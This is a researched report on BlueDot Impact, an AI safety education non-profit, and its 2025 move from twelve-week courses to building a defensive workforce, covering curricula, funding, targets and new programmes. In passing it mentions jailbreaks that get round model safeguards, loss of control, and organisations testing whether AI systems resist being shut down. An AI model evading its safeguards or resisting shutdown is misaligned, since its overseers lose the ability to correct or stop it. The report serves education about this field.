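# BlueDot Impact's 2025 change of strategy: from AI safety courses to building a workforce

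## BlueDot's courses before the change, 2021 to early 2025

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through technical research, policy or society's defences. BlueDot mostly does field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or coordination of the people who do that work. In its first years it relied on cohort-based courses, in which a small group reads the same material and meets regularly for a discussion led by a facilitator. In 2025 it began to replace those courses and took up a new mission to "build the workforce that protects humanity" (BlueDot Impact, *About us*). The older courses grew out of a reading group that kept losing its newcomers.

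### From a reading group to an organisation

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Jamie Bernardi, who later co-founded BlueDot, ran it. Many people wanted to join, but newcomers could not follow the conversation and soon stopped coming, while the regulars kept explaining the same few concepts. Beginners elsewhere were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, or to ask a researcher for a conversation. But the posts were in no particular order, and researchers did not have time to teach everyone the basics.

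Dewi Erwan, also a co-founder of BlueDot and now its chief executive, took the problem to Richard Ngo in November 2020. Ngo was then a PhD student at Cambridge working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He offered to draw up a curriculum. Ten organisers of local AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021, in two groups of five.

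Erwan had been preparing a larger course in Cambridge, but because of the pandemic he opened applications online instead. He expected about 50. Bernardi remembers 230 people applying from around the world, while Erwan's write-up from the time gives slightly higher counts of 258 and 268. Erwan said lockdowns may have increased the numbers. He accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators.

Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) sets out the next version of the syllabus. It began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, then covered why such a system might acquire goals its makers did not want and how that could end in catastrophe. In the second half, students read about remedies, including training AI on human feedback, splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, and interpretability,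 the study of what happens inside a neural network. One week included agent foundations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical work on how goal-directed systems reason. BlueDot later dropped this topic. The last week before the projects covered governance.

Erwan and Bernardi's team founded BlueDot as a separate organisation in August 2022 to work on courses full-time. It had not yet settled on one subject. The episode notes to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) list courses on AGI and alternative proteins, and a planned course on catastrophic biological risks. The last of these became a pilot course on pandemics in 2023 for 100 medical, public health and synthetic biology professionals, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*.

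The number of participants in BlueDot Impact's courses at least doubled from 2023 to 2024. BlueDot reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, while an outside estimate from March 2025 put the 2024 total at about 2,500. Neither source defines its figure, but the two may differ because only one includes the short courses that BlueDot had begun to offer by then.

### How a course worked

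By 2024 the standard course lasted twelve weeks and required at least five hours a week. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* describes it as eight weeks of learning and a four-week "project sprint". BlueDot kept the course part-time because it expected the most capable people to have demanding jobs already.

Applicants to the courses answered three open questions, and staff ranked them on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". Staff looked mainly for a concrete account of what the person would do after the course and how that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. BlueDot later reviewed the alignment applications it had rejected for June 2024. It found that 54% were too vague on this point and another 35% came from people who had misunderstood what the course was for. In the invented examples in BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*,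 an engineer who wants a clothing shop's recommendation system to be reliable and fair is a poor fit, a data scientist removing bias from credit models is a moderate one, and a researcher working on the oversight of advanced AI is a good one.

Adam Jones, who helped to run the alignment course, compared BlueDot's rankings of applicants with what students went on to do. In the March 2024 round, facilitators singled out 11% of the "strong yes" students as especially promising, against 5% of the rest. But the "strong yes" students attended no more regularly, and only slightly more of them submitted a high-quality project (14% against 12%). Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, suggested that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out. He also spot-checked some rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot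 should probably have taken them. The number of available facilitators usually limited the number of places, so rejections often reflected BlueDot's capacity as much as the quality of the applicant.

Successful applicants confirmed their place by filling in a form with the hours they were free. Software then sorted them into cohorts of five to eight people with similar experience and compatible timetables. Applications for the March 2024 round closed on 7 February and the course began on 3 March. BlueDot could not have moved that quickly two years earlier, when two people needed two weeks just to evaluate applications. Students could move to another cohort for a week if their plans changed, and Jones (2024) reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that they made 1,052 requests to switch in the March 2024 round.

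In a typical week, each student spent two to three hours on readings and exercises, then joined a two-hour video discussion. The facilitator followed a session plan. Popular activities included researching different cases and teaching them to a partner, and taking sides on a statement and debating it in pairs. Students told BlueDot that having to face their group kept them reading. They also seem to have remembered the outline of what they read. In BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, most people could still explain how companies use human ratings to shape a language model's answers, even though they had studied it about eight weeks earlier. Few could give the technical steps. The interviews covered only people who had stayed to the end of the learning phase, because those who had dropped out did not reply.

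Many students dropped out, although fewer than is usual for online courses. Bernardi put BlueDot's average completion rate at about 75%, compared with figures often as low as 20% on Coursera, a large commercial course platform. Attendance in 2024 was a little below that average, with 71% of students coming to the eighth session of the March alignment course and 67% to the eighth session of the June one. Only about 30% of the March students missed no more than one session with their own cohort, though this stricter measure counts a week spent with another cohort as an absence.

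The project was the weakest part of the early courses and improved the most. Students had roughly 20 hours to produce something relevant to AI safety, such as an experiment, an explanatory article or a policy analysis. In the February 2023 alignment course, 17% of participants submitted a project. This rose to 36% in March 2024 and 50% that June, after BlueDot stopped reshuffling the cohorts before the project phase and gave students templates and firmer weekly goals. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) also reports that the share of submissions rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56%, though this comparison is weaker because BlueDot formally recruited outside judges for the first time in June. Overall, Jones concluded that students picked up knowledge very well, but that the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job on their motivation and skills.

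The courses were free to students and funded by grants. BlueDot considered charging, but when it asked applicants the most they would pay, their answers ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several promising civil servants and students said that any real cost would keep them out.

### Why a course might build a field

Bernardi later explained the reasoning behind the courses in an essay for people thinking of starting their own. He argued that a field forms when people think about a problem together within roughly the same framework, which a course can provide. The course designer selects and orders the best existing explanations, giving students a common vocabulary they can use to build on the ideas or criticize them. Students also meet each other, which matters in a young field with no established career path, where people tend to find jobs and collaborators through someone they know. Employers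 benefit too, because they can meet candidates who already understand the problem.

He thought a subject was ready for a course when more people were interested in it than the existing ways of learning it could absorb, as was true of AI safety in 2020. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had promoted the problem for years but offered few ways to get into the field.

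Some people already in the field doubted that a course was necessary. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and suspected that anyone serious would do the same. Bernardi agreed that a person willing to work through the sources alone would probably become a good researcher. But he argued that even the most able people lose time building their own reading list and may miss the most important ideas, and that a field eventually needs more people than the few who will persist without help. An open curriculum also lets outsiders see the gaps in existing work and gives them the confidence to fill those gaps. One of the students BlueDot interviewed in 2024 had studied an old version of the curriculum alone and regretted not starting with the facilitated course.

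The other, more serious objection was that a course explaining how powerful AGI could be might inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considered this worry reasonable before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few people thought AGI was within reach. He answered that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI, so the course could draw little extra attention to it. But applicants knew what kind of course they were applying to, so their stated motives are weak evidence, and the point about ChatGPT does not apply to the rounds that ran before its release. Bernardi admitted that he had not satisfied everyone, but judged the risk worth taking.

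He also acknowledged the limits. Five hours a week for eight weeks cannot teach machine learning to someone who doesn't know it. Because people apply to a course when they already care about its subject, its organisers can never be sure what their students would have done without it. This problem of the counterfactual effect applies to every later claim about what BlueDot's graduates achieved.

### The 2024 strategy and the courses of March 2025

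In June 2024 Erwan set out a two-year plan in BlueDot Impact's *Case for support*, an appeal to donors for $5 million. The plan focused on the people who would steer AI and synthetic biology. Erwan wrote that governments struggled to attract and train talent, while technology companies had the talent but also had strong reasons to move fast and cut corners. BlueDot would therefore train "thousands of the world's most influential decision-makers" in both fields. The appeal is in some tension with Bernardi's reply to his critics, because it counts the training of technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic among BlueDot's successes, and both companies are in the race it describes.

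Most of the plan was to expand BlueDot's existing work. BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, with the cost per student falling from £1,200 to £550. It would hire more "teaching fellows", paid facilitators who each led five to ten cohorts, and write more of its own teaching material. In 2025 it would design five to ten new courses, on subjects such as cybersecurity for AI companies and pandemic policy. It also planned to open its software to the roughly 100 student groups that were running their own versions of the courses, often from out-of-date curricula. The appeal cited evidence about graduates' careers, but its targets for the coming years were numbers of students and courses.

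The money came from Open Philanthropy, BlueDot's main known funder, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* (2024) puts the grant at £3,867,018, or about $4.98 million, over two years, almost exactly what Erwan had asked for. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists a lower figure for the same purpose. Its *BlueDot Impact* (2024) gives $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025, but doesn't explain why. The award may have shrunk by half, or another funder may have taken on part of it.

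By then BlueDot had started moving away from the twelve-week format. Jones proposed modular AI safety courses in September 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts*. BlueDot's teaching brand, AI Safety Fundamentals, was also offering a five-day intensive version of the alignment course, called *AI Alignment Fast-Track*. The acceptance rates for BlueDot's recent AI courses, as of March 2025, are listed below. "Transformative AI" in two of the course titles means AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

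| Course | Length | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 12 weeks | 47% |
| AI alignment | 12 weeks | 28% |
| Economics of Transformative AI | 9 weeks | 27% |
| Introduction to Transformative AI | 5 days | roughly 60 to 70% |

The long courses ran only about once every three months, so anyone who missed a deadline or didn't get in had a long wait. The five-day introduction ran almost every week and could take far more people. BlueDot still had a team of only six, and its stretch goal for 2025 was now 10,000 participants, twice the number in Erwan's appeal the previous summer.

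## The 2025 plan and what it replaced

In March 2025 BlueDot still set its goals mainly by the number of people taking its courses. By August it had a broader plan, set out in a blog post about its future courses (BlueDot Impact, 2025). The new courses would cover topics from technical research to how society might cope with dangerous AI, and BlueDot would also start finding jobs for its students.

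### From o3 to defence-in-depth

BlueDot's case for the change starts with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. Such models work through a problem in many steps before answering. o3's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts, and BlueDot concluded that progress would not slow down. Staff then reviewed the existing courses and decided they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

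BlueDot doesn't explain how the second point follows from the first. Faster progress is a good reason to train people sooner, and perhaps in shorter courses, but less obviously a reason to teach more subjects. Its reasoning may be that if AGI could arrive before researchers know how to align it, society also needs other protections.

The timing also suggests that o3 probably widened and sped up a change that had already begun. Jones had proposed modular courses that September, and the first five-day introduction ran from 2 to 6 December, according to BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024), about two weeks before OpenAI announced the model. BlueDot had also used the word "workforce" before, writing in a 2024 profile on the conference app Swapcard that the world needed a "significantly more capable and well-resourced workforce" to steer new technologies.

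After the review, BlueDot interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and read published work on strategy. It asked them:

- how soon AI would be capable enough to pose major risks
- how much it would cost to keep such systems under control
- how quickly the most advanced capabilities would spread to bad actors
- whether AI would make it easier to attack society or to defend it
- how much evidence governments would need before they acted.

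The answers led to opposite strategies. People who worried most about bad actors leaned towards central government control over who trains and deploys AI, while those who worried most about the concentration of power preferred to let many groups train AI and to make society more resilient. BlueDot does not say how many people held each view.

BlueDot adopted defence-in-depth rather than choosing between them. Defence-in-depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not cause disaster. BlueDot modelled its approach on engineering, where a nuclear reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safes on its control rods, and an airliner has a second pilot and duplicate machinery. It proposed five layers for AI.

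| Layer | Purpose | Example of the work | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous AI | Compute governance, which means controls on the chips that train AI | Chip security experts |
| Detect | Find out what an AI system can do before it causes harm | Capability evaluations, which test a system for dangerous skills | Capability evaluators |
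| Constrain | Keep a system under control even if it has dangerous capabilities | Defences against jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards | Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to threats that AI enables | Crisis response systems | Crisis responders |
| Adapt | Manage the wider changes that AGI brings and spread its benefits | Economic policy reform | Economists |

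BlueDot called these five layers "one useful way" of sorting the work, and it has not kept to them strictly. In *Start Contributing*, BlueDot outlines its AGI Strategy course with only three: prevent, constrain and withstand. According to the notes to Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), a podcast interview with BlueDot's product manager, the approach focuses on three dangers. These are weaker human oversight in high-risk settings such as warfare, terrorism with weapons such as engineered pathogens, and the concentration of wealth and power.

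### From layers to a workforce

BlueDot reasoned that some safeguards will fail and nobody knows which will hold, so many different types of people must work on every layer. It concluded that the field needs "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers".

The first half of this is sensible. If any safeguard might fail, training everyone to work on the same one would be unwise. An organisation that runs courses has another reason to spread its efforts, because its graduates will have to work under whichever strategy governments choose, and it can't make that choice for them.

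BlueDot uses this argument to support building a large workforce, but each layer could draw on many professions and still employ few people. BlueDot adds that each layer needs "dozens of specialisations", which would come to a few hundred across all five. It doesn't estimate how many people each specialisation requires, or show that a shortage of people is what holds the work back. A treaty on AI, for example, might fail because governments don't want it, however many trained negotiators they employ.

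The benefit of having several layers also depends on whether they fail independently. If each of five layers lets through one threat in five and their failures are unrelated, about one threat in 3,000 gets past them all. But if there is a 10% chance that something disables every layer at once, the overall chance of failure is at least 10%, however good the layers are otherwise. BlueDot's own notes list governance as a requirement for all five layers, so a government that is unwilling or unable to enforce its rules could weaken several of them together.

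The comparison with a nuclear reactor is also flawed because some people may see a safeguard in AI policy as a threat, whereas backup cooling does not make the containment vessel more dangerous. Strict central control over training would strengthen the "prevent" layer, but the interviewees who feared concentrated power might see that control as the danger. BlueDot accepted that people would "disagree fiercely" about what counts as dangerous. It said the debate should be about how thick each layer should be, but that question already accounted for most of the disagreement between the people at either end of its interviews.

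Defence-in-depth can still work as a way to organise a set of courses, because students can learn about both strategies without BlueDot having to decide which is right. But BlueDot can't use it to work out how large the workforce should be, or how to divide people between the layers.

### The planned courses and the specialist's job

BlueDot planned courses at three levels. The first was Future of AI, a two-hour introduction open to everyone. The second had four parallel tracks:

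- AGI Strategy, for leaders and entrepreneurs
- AI Governance, for people who shape policy in companies, national governments or international bodies
- Defensive Engineering, for people who build resilient infrastructure and response systems
- Technical AI Safety, for machine-learning engineers.

The third level would be intensive programmes on particular problems. BlueDot left their subjects open until it had hired people to design them. It intended to launch the second level first, in late 2025, and the rest over the following year.

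Two of the four tracks had clear predecessors in the old governance and alignment courses. AGI Strategy and Defensive Engineering departed further from the old courses, because they were meant for people who might start or build something rather than go into research or policy. BlueDot expected governance graduates to work across all five layers, and technical graduates to work at least on detecting and constraining dangerous AI, so the tracks did not correspond to the layers.

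A specialist would run each track, and the job description shows the change in BlueDot's thinking more clearly than the course list does. The specialist would look for gaps in the field, recruit and train people to fill them, and place those people in jobs. BlueDot Impact's July 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, roughly divided the working week into 20% strategy, 20% finding and assessing candidates, 30% designing training and 30% placement. The specialist would run courses every one to four weeks. BlueDot revised the advertisement in August and told applicants that "Courses are just one tool in your arsenal". The specialist might instead run a bootcamp or design training for a single institution.

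This gave one person a lot of responsibility. To attract applicants, BlueDot pointed to two former specialists. Luke Drago had redesigned the governance course, recruited 20 to 30 facilitators for it and later co-founded a company. Jones had connected "tens of promising graduates" with jobs and now worked at Anthropic. BlueDot promised that a new specialist could likewise become a leading expert within one or two years. This carried a risk for BlueDot, because placing graduates depends on relationships with employers, and a specialist who leaves may take those relationships with them. BlueDot had five full-time staff in July and wanted to hire at least ten specialists by 2027.

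### Changing targets

BlueDot Impact's public targets changed several times within a few months. In May 2025 it told applicants for a programme management job that it planned to bring AI safety education to "millions" that year, place 1,000 people in high-impact roles and raise $30 million. BlueDot uses "high-impact role" to mean a graduate's job that it considers important to AI safety or biosecurity. By its own count, about 1,000 graduates already held such jobs after three years of work, and it hoped to match that total in one year.

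By July BlueDot had changed its target from millions of people to about 100,000 a year, or roughly 300 a day, all of whom would take Future of AI. It had also moved the deadline to 2027. It wanted to raise at least $25 million, but no longer gave a target for placements. In September, BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead* again set a placement target, of more than 4,000 people in high-impact AI safety work by 2027, including people who would found or lead organisations. It dropped the fundraising target because Open Philanthropy had provided $25 million in July.

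The target of 100,000 people a year involved much less teaching per person than the old twelve-week course, which expected at least 60 hours of work from each student. At two hours each, 100,000 people would spend about as many hours learning as 3,300 students on the old course, which is close to the number of people BlueDot reported teaching in 2024. Money was also a reason for changing the format. AI Safety Fundamentals put the cost of its five-day alignment course at roughly £600 per participant. At that price, teaching 100,000 people a year would cost £60 million, so the target was realistic only for a course that needed very little staff time for each extra student.

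BlueDot Impact said on its website in 2026 that over 10,000 people had taken its courses in total. That is far below 100,000 a year, but the comparison may be unfair because the 10,000 figure describes cohort-based courses and may leave out Future of AI.

BlueDot Impact gave its most ambitious number in a post about helping entrepreneurs start new organisations. It wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and that this needed to rise to 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". The post is undated, but its contents place it in late 2025.

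That would be 50 times as many people. Over five years, the field would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year:

2,000 × 2.19⁵ ≈ 100,000

At a steady growth rate, the field would have roughly 4,400 people after one year, 21,000 after three and 46,000 after four. Employers would therefore have to absorb some 54,000 newcomers, more than half of the final workforce, in the last year. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, only about four years remain and the field would have to grow nearly 2.7-fold annually.

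BlueDot's figure of 100,000 is best read as a statement of ambition. BlueDot introduced it with the words "We believe" and did not show a calculation, break the number down by layer or occupation, or explain which disasters a field of, say, 20,000 people would fail to prevent.

A proper estimate could start with the number of people each individual problem needs. BlueDot came close to this in the same post, where it described three weeks of research into stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time. But it then estimated the cost, $1 billion to $20 billion for North America, not the number of people needed, and the people it most wanted were a few experienced entrepreneurs. In this example, at least, money and leadership seem to have been scarcer than trained staff.

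It is also unclear who would count toward the 100,000. The five-layer plan includes economists, cybersecurity specialists and crisis responders, which are already large professions. The target would be much easier to reach if it included members of those professions who turned to AI risks than if it covered only dedicated AI safety staff. BlueDot's current figures are unclear in the same way. If 1,000 of its graduates hold high-impact jobs and the whole field has 2,000 full-time workers, either half the field has taken a BlueDot course or the two figures count different things. The second is more likely, since high-impact roles include jobs in biosecurity.

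BlueDot's target of 4,000 placements by 2027 is about 4% of the 98,000 additional workers it said the world needed.

### What BlueDot dropped

BlueDot explained why it merged its websites, but it seems to have let the old courses lapse without giving a reason for each. The only explanation that applies to all of them is BlueDot's judgement that they were not comprehensive enough.

| What ended | What is known of the date | BlueDot's specific reason |
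|---|---|---|
| AI alignment, 12 weeks | No closing date found; among BlueDot's recent courses in March 2025 | None found |
| AI alignment, 5 days | Final round on 24 February 2025 | None found |
| AI governance, 12 weeks | Self-paced version on offer by July 2025 | None found |
| Economics of Transformative AI, 9 weeks | Last known round in February 2025 | None found |
| Introduction to Transformative AI, 5 days | Still open to applicants in spring 2025 | None found |
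| Separate course websites | Merged in 2025, after Future of AI opened | Easier navigation, less technical work and a clearer identity |

BlueDot shortened its governance course before dropping the old format. It credits Drago with cutting the course from twelve weeks to five but doesn't say when, and figures from March 2025 still list it as twelve weeks. By July, the Effective Altruism opportunities board listed BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* as self-paced, so students could work through the material without a cohort.

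The loss of the economics course is harder to reconcile with the new plan. BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI* offered economists five weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project, and BlueDot expected at the time to run more rounds. A five-day version, *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*, had 20 places, and its page is still online with the old invitation to apply. A few months later, BlueDot named economists first among the people who would help society adapt to AGI, yet it designed none of its four new tracks for them. Perhaps it meant to return to economics in the advanced programmes.

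BlueDot Impact's five-day introduction, *Intro to Transformative AI*, had a more obvious successor in *Future of AI*, which took over as the course for beginners. The five-day course took three hours a day, with discussions in small groups, and offered only 20 places at a time. *Future of AI* took two hours instead of about 15, and any number of people could complete its interactive demonstrations and exercises. BlueDot doesn't describe it as a replacement, but a course with 20 places could hardly have reached 300 people a day.

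BlueDot explained more fully why it merged its websites. For years it had taught under separate names, including AI Safety Fundamentals, Biosecurity Fundamentals and, earlier, Alternative Protein Fundamentals. It gave three reasons for putting everything under its own name. Many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity and would find them more easily in one place. Staff would no longer have to copy every change across several sites. And it would be clearer that the courses shared a mission and a standard of quality. These reasons were administrative, and BlueDot did not mention o3 or defence-in-depth among them. Former students kept their materials and certificates.

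### The earlier removal of agent foundations

BlueDot Impact dropped agent foundations, the theoretical topic in the 2021 alignment syllabus, before the 2025 plan. The topic was already less prominent by early 2023. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, lists it as an alternative to governance, the default topic for the seventh week. The online archive of the 2023 course still has a unit on it, BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* (2023). But BlueDot's March 2024 session plan for facilitators has no session on it, so BlueDot must have removed it between the 2023 course and the March 2024 round.

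BlueDot Impact wrote a guide to topics that its 2024 course left out, explaining that eight part-time weeks could not cover everything. It described one of these topics, agent foundations, as "in some ways" the basic science of alignment. It also acknowledged that the course focused on today's kind of AI, even though future systems might work differently.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, however, because BlueDot chose practical work over theory when it had room for another subject. The March 2024 course had seven learning sessions, and that June BlueDot added an eighth (BlueDot Impact, 2024). The new session covered robustness to attempts to make a model misbehave, unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and control, which limits the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Researchers were actively working on these topics, participants had asked about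 them, and they apply directly to existing models.

One commenter on LessWrong, a public forum where many people debate AI safety, complained that the course seemed designed to send students into experimental work on AI companies' alignment teams. The commenter cited the missing unit and a short BlueDot course on why alignment is difficult, in which three-fifths of the material covered training models on human or AI feedback. BlueDot's choices could shape the whole field because most people recommended it to beginners and there was no well-known alternative.

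A commenter on the EA Forum thought the removal was reasonable, even while considering a new course on the more theoretical side of alignment. If AGI is close, slow theoretical work has less time to pay off. Most beginners would also gain little from a single week on such a difficult subject, and some would wonder why they were studying it.

The two commenters may have been closer than they sound, because both wanted a separate course for people seriously interested in theory. Their positions differ on whether experiments on current models will teach researchers enough to align much more powerful ones. If so, BlueDot was right to spend its limited time on them. Otherwise, short timelines make the neglect of theory more worrying, because the field has less time to discover its mistake.

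The 2025 plan did not bring back agent foundations, although BlueDot promised to cover "every aspect of AI safety". BlueDot included philosophers in its list of occupations, but placed them beside economists, among the people who would help society adapt. Anyone who wanted to work on agent foundations would have had to look for it in a technical track meant for machine-learning engineers.

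## What was built, from autumn 2025 to December 2026

BlueDot already had the money for its new courses when it announced them. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it a grant of $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about $8.5 million a year, roughly seven times the annual rate of the 2024 grant, which was revised to $2,468,511 over two years. The 2025 grant was for general support, so BlueDot could spend it on anything within its mission.

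Open Philanthropy had also changed its description of BlueDot. When it gave £300,000 in 2023, it described BlueDot as a provider of online courses that help people increase the impact of their careers (Longterm Wiki, *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*). It used the same description in 2024. In 2025 it wrote that BlueDot's mission was to build the workforce "needed to safely navigate transformative AI".

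In late 2025 BlueDot Impact said it had raised $34 million since 2022, three-quarters of it from the new grant. By November 2026 the total was $71 million, so BlueDot had raised another $37 million in about a year, more than in the previous three years combined. BlueDot gives only the total and does not name the donors.

The staff grew more slowly than the budget. In mid-2025 BlueDot Impact had five full-time employees in London and planned to expand to Washington. It chose San Francisco instead and moved its headquarters there in 2026. Around the end of 2025 it planned to grow from eight people to more than 25 within a year, according to its job advertisement *Head of Operations*. It had 20 by November 2026 and plans to have 50 by November 2027.

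Only seven of those 20 people work in the courses team. Nine work on grants, special projects, in-person programmes and "talent investing". BlueDot had wanted at least ten specialists by 2027, each training and placing people in one area, but just two employees have that title, one in technical AI safety and one in biosecurity. No job title on the staff page mentions governance. The talent investing team has a head and a "talent investor" for biosecurity. BlueDot doesn't explain "talent investing" on that page, but the team may have taken over the part of the specialist's job that involved finding and placing people.

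### The AGI Strategy course

The AGI Strategy course was open to applicants by mid-September 2025, when Into AI Safety recommended it to listeners. It has become the entry point to BlueDot's other courses, and BlueDot tells applicants that most people start with it. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* lists three intended audiences: professionals who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance jobs who want the wider picture first, and ambitious newcomers.

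The course takes 25 hours, less than half as long as the old twelve-week courses. Students can finish it in five days at five hours a day, or in five weeks at five hours a week. For each of the five units, they read and write for three hours, then join a two-hour video discussion with about eight others and a facilitator. BlueDot kept the small discussion groups but dropped the four-week project. In the last unit, students choose a problem, spend an hour studying it further and plan what to do next.

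BlueDot rewrote much of the *AGI Strategy* syllabus in 2026. On 2 April, the syllabus still had a unit on defence-in-depth, with three layers instead of the original plan's five. By 27 September, a unit called "Strategies for the AGI Transition" had replaced that unit.

| Unit | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future that students want | What is at stake, competition between developers, and "the Hugging Face incident" |
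| 2 | Technical trends and whether progress will speed up | Much the same |
| 3 | Options: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics, collapse of critical infrastructure | Loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse |
| 4 | Preventing, constraining and withstanding dangerous AI | The technical challenge, pacing, alternative strategies and objections |
| 5 | Choosing a problem and making a plan | Much the same, with in-person programmes as a possible next step |

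BlueDot does not seem to have explained the rewrite. Part of it was probably routine updating, since the lesson on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is new. But the balance of the course also changed. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was not one of the four options in April but came first in September. The closest of the earlier options was gradual disempowerment, a slower process in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. BlueDot also removed the lessons on infrastructure collapse and on withstanding dangerous AI. Students now seem to spend more time on how to manage the arrival of AGI and less on how society could survive its misuse.

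The new fourth unit may also be less neutral between strategies than the unit on defence-in-depth. The September lesson titles refer to "the strategy" and then to "alternative strategies", which suggests that students learn one main approach and compare others with it. They also examine objections and write their own assessment, so BlueDot may not expect them to agree with that approach.

### Planned and delivered courses

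In its August 2025 plan, *Course portfolio vision*, BlueDot Impact intended to launch its full set of courses within twelve months. By November 2026, it had delivered three of the four main tracks. The table compares the plan with the courses on BlueDot's home page that month. The lengths of the governance, technical and biosecurity courses come from an earlier BlueDot list.

| Planned in August 2025 | On offer in November 2026 |
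|---|---|
| Future of AI, 2 hours | Free introduction, 90 minutes |
| AGI Strategy | AGI Strategy, 25 hours |
| AI Governance | Frontier AI Governance, 25 hours |
| Technical AI Safety | Technical AI Safety, 30 hours |
| Defensive Engineering | No course |
| Advanced programmes on particular problems | No close equivalent among the online courses |
| Not one of the four tracks | Biosecurity, 30 hours |

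In August 2025 BlueDot was still looking for an expert to run Defensive Engineering, its track on resilient infrastructure and response systems, and it may never have found one. Some of the track's subject matter is now in the biosecurity course, which covers how to prevent, detect and respond to pandemics, including attacks that use AI. That course is open to engineers and requires no background in biology, but it doesn't replace training in how to protect power grids or water systems. The September version of AGI Strategy also no longer has a lesson on the collapse of such infrastructure.

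BlueDot had planned for its advanced level to be specialised, but the longest course listed in BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, the Deep Field Fellowship, is broad. It is for people who are new to the field or know only one part of it and want "the whole picture". The fellowship runs full-time for eight weeks in San Francisco, and BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food. The next round starts in February 2027. Two other programmes are closer to the original plan. An AI Security Bootcamp teaches practical security skills to technical people, and the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint is a 30-hour online course in which students with coding experience carry out a project with weekly mentoring.

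BlueDot's totals suggest that it trained few people while it was replacing its courses. Its annual figures add up to 4,800 participants by the end of 2024. It reported "over 5,000" in autumn 2025 and "over 6,000" around the end of that year. Its stretch goal for 2025 alone had been 10,000. Growth then picked up, and by late 2026 the total was between 10,000 and 12,000, depending on which of BlueDot's pages is more up to date. Although rounded, these figures imply that the new courses reached at least 3,000 people in 2026, and perhaps nearly 6,000.

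BlueDot also says that 25% of graduates take "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It does not define the term on its home page or explain how it counts graduates who don't report back.

### Incubator weeks

BlueDot launched AGI Strategy with a $1 million fund for students' projects, which made grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Within two months, the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures, for a total of about $50 million. By then, BlueDot had spent $130,000 of the fund on two projects, one to assess the risks of AI for insurers and the other to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

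BlueDot Impact invited a few of the founders to an "incubator week". The first brought seven people to its London office in autumn 2025. BlueDot explained in *Announcing incubator week v2* that training was not enough because there were too few ambitious organisations for graduates to join. Participants began the week by working out step by step how a threat might develop. They then called experts, tested possible solutions and pitched a new organisation to BlueDot on the Friday.

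BlueDot gave £50,000 to Exona, a start-up from the first group, which helps insurance companies price AI risks. Its two founders had been quantitative analysts at Bank of America, according to BlueDot's podcast, *BlueDot Stories*. Exona soon raised more money and began hiring. It is a good example of what BlueDot hoped for, because its founders brought expertise from another industry and created jobs in AI safety instead of competing for existing ones.

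BlueDot scheduled two more incubator weeks for November and December 2025. In May 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* still listed three cohorts, so BlueDot had apparently paused the programme over the winter. According to the listing, those cohorts had produced 11 companies and raised more than $500,000. By late 2026 BlueDot had moved the programme to San Francisco and asked people to apply with a potential co-founder. A successful pair could receive up to $200,000 within two weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* now reports 50 participants in total and more than $10 million in outside funding. Some participants are building organisations to test whether AI systems resist being shut down, and others to track undeclared computing power, which could help verify a treaty.

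The rise from $500,000 to $10 million in about six months is hard to interpret without a breakdown by company, because one or two large investments could account for most of it. BlueDot also chose people who were likely to succeed anyway, and some had raised millions before they met BlueDot, so the total is weak evidence of how much five days of training added.

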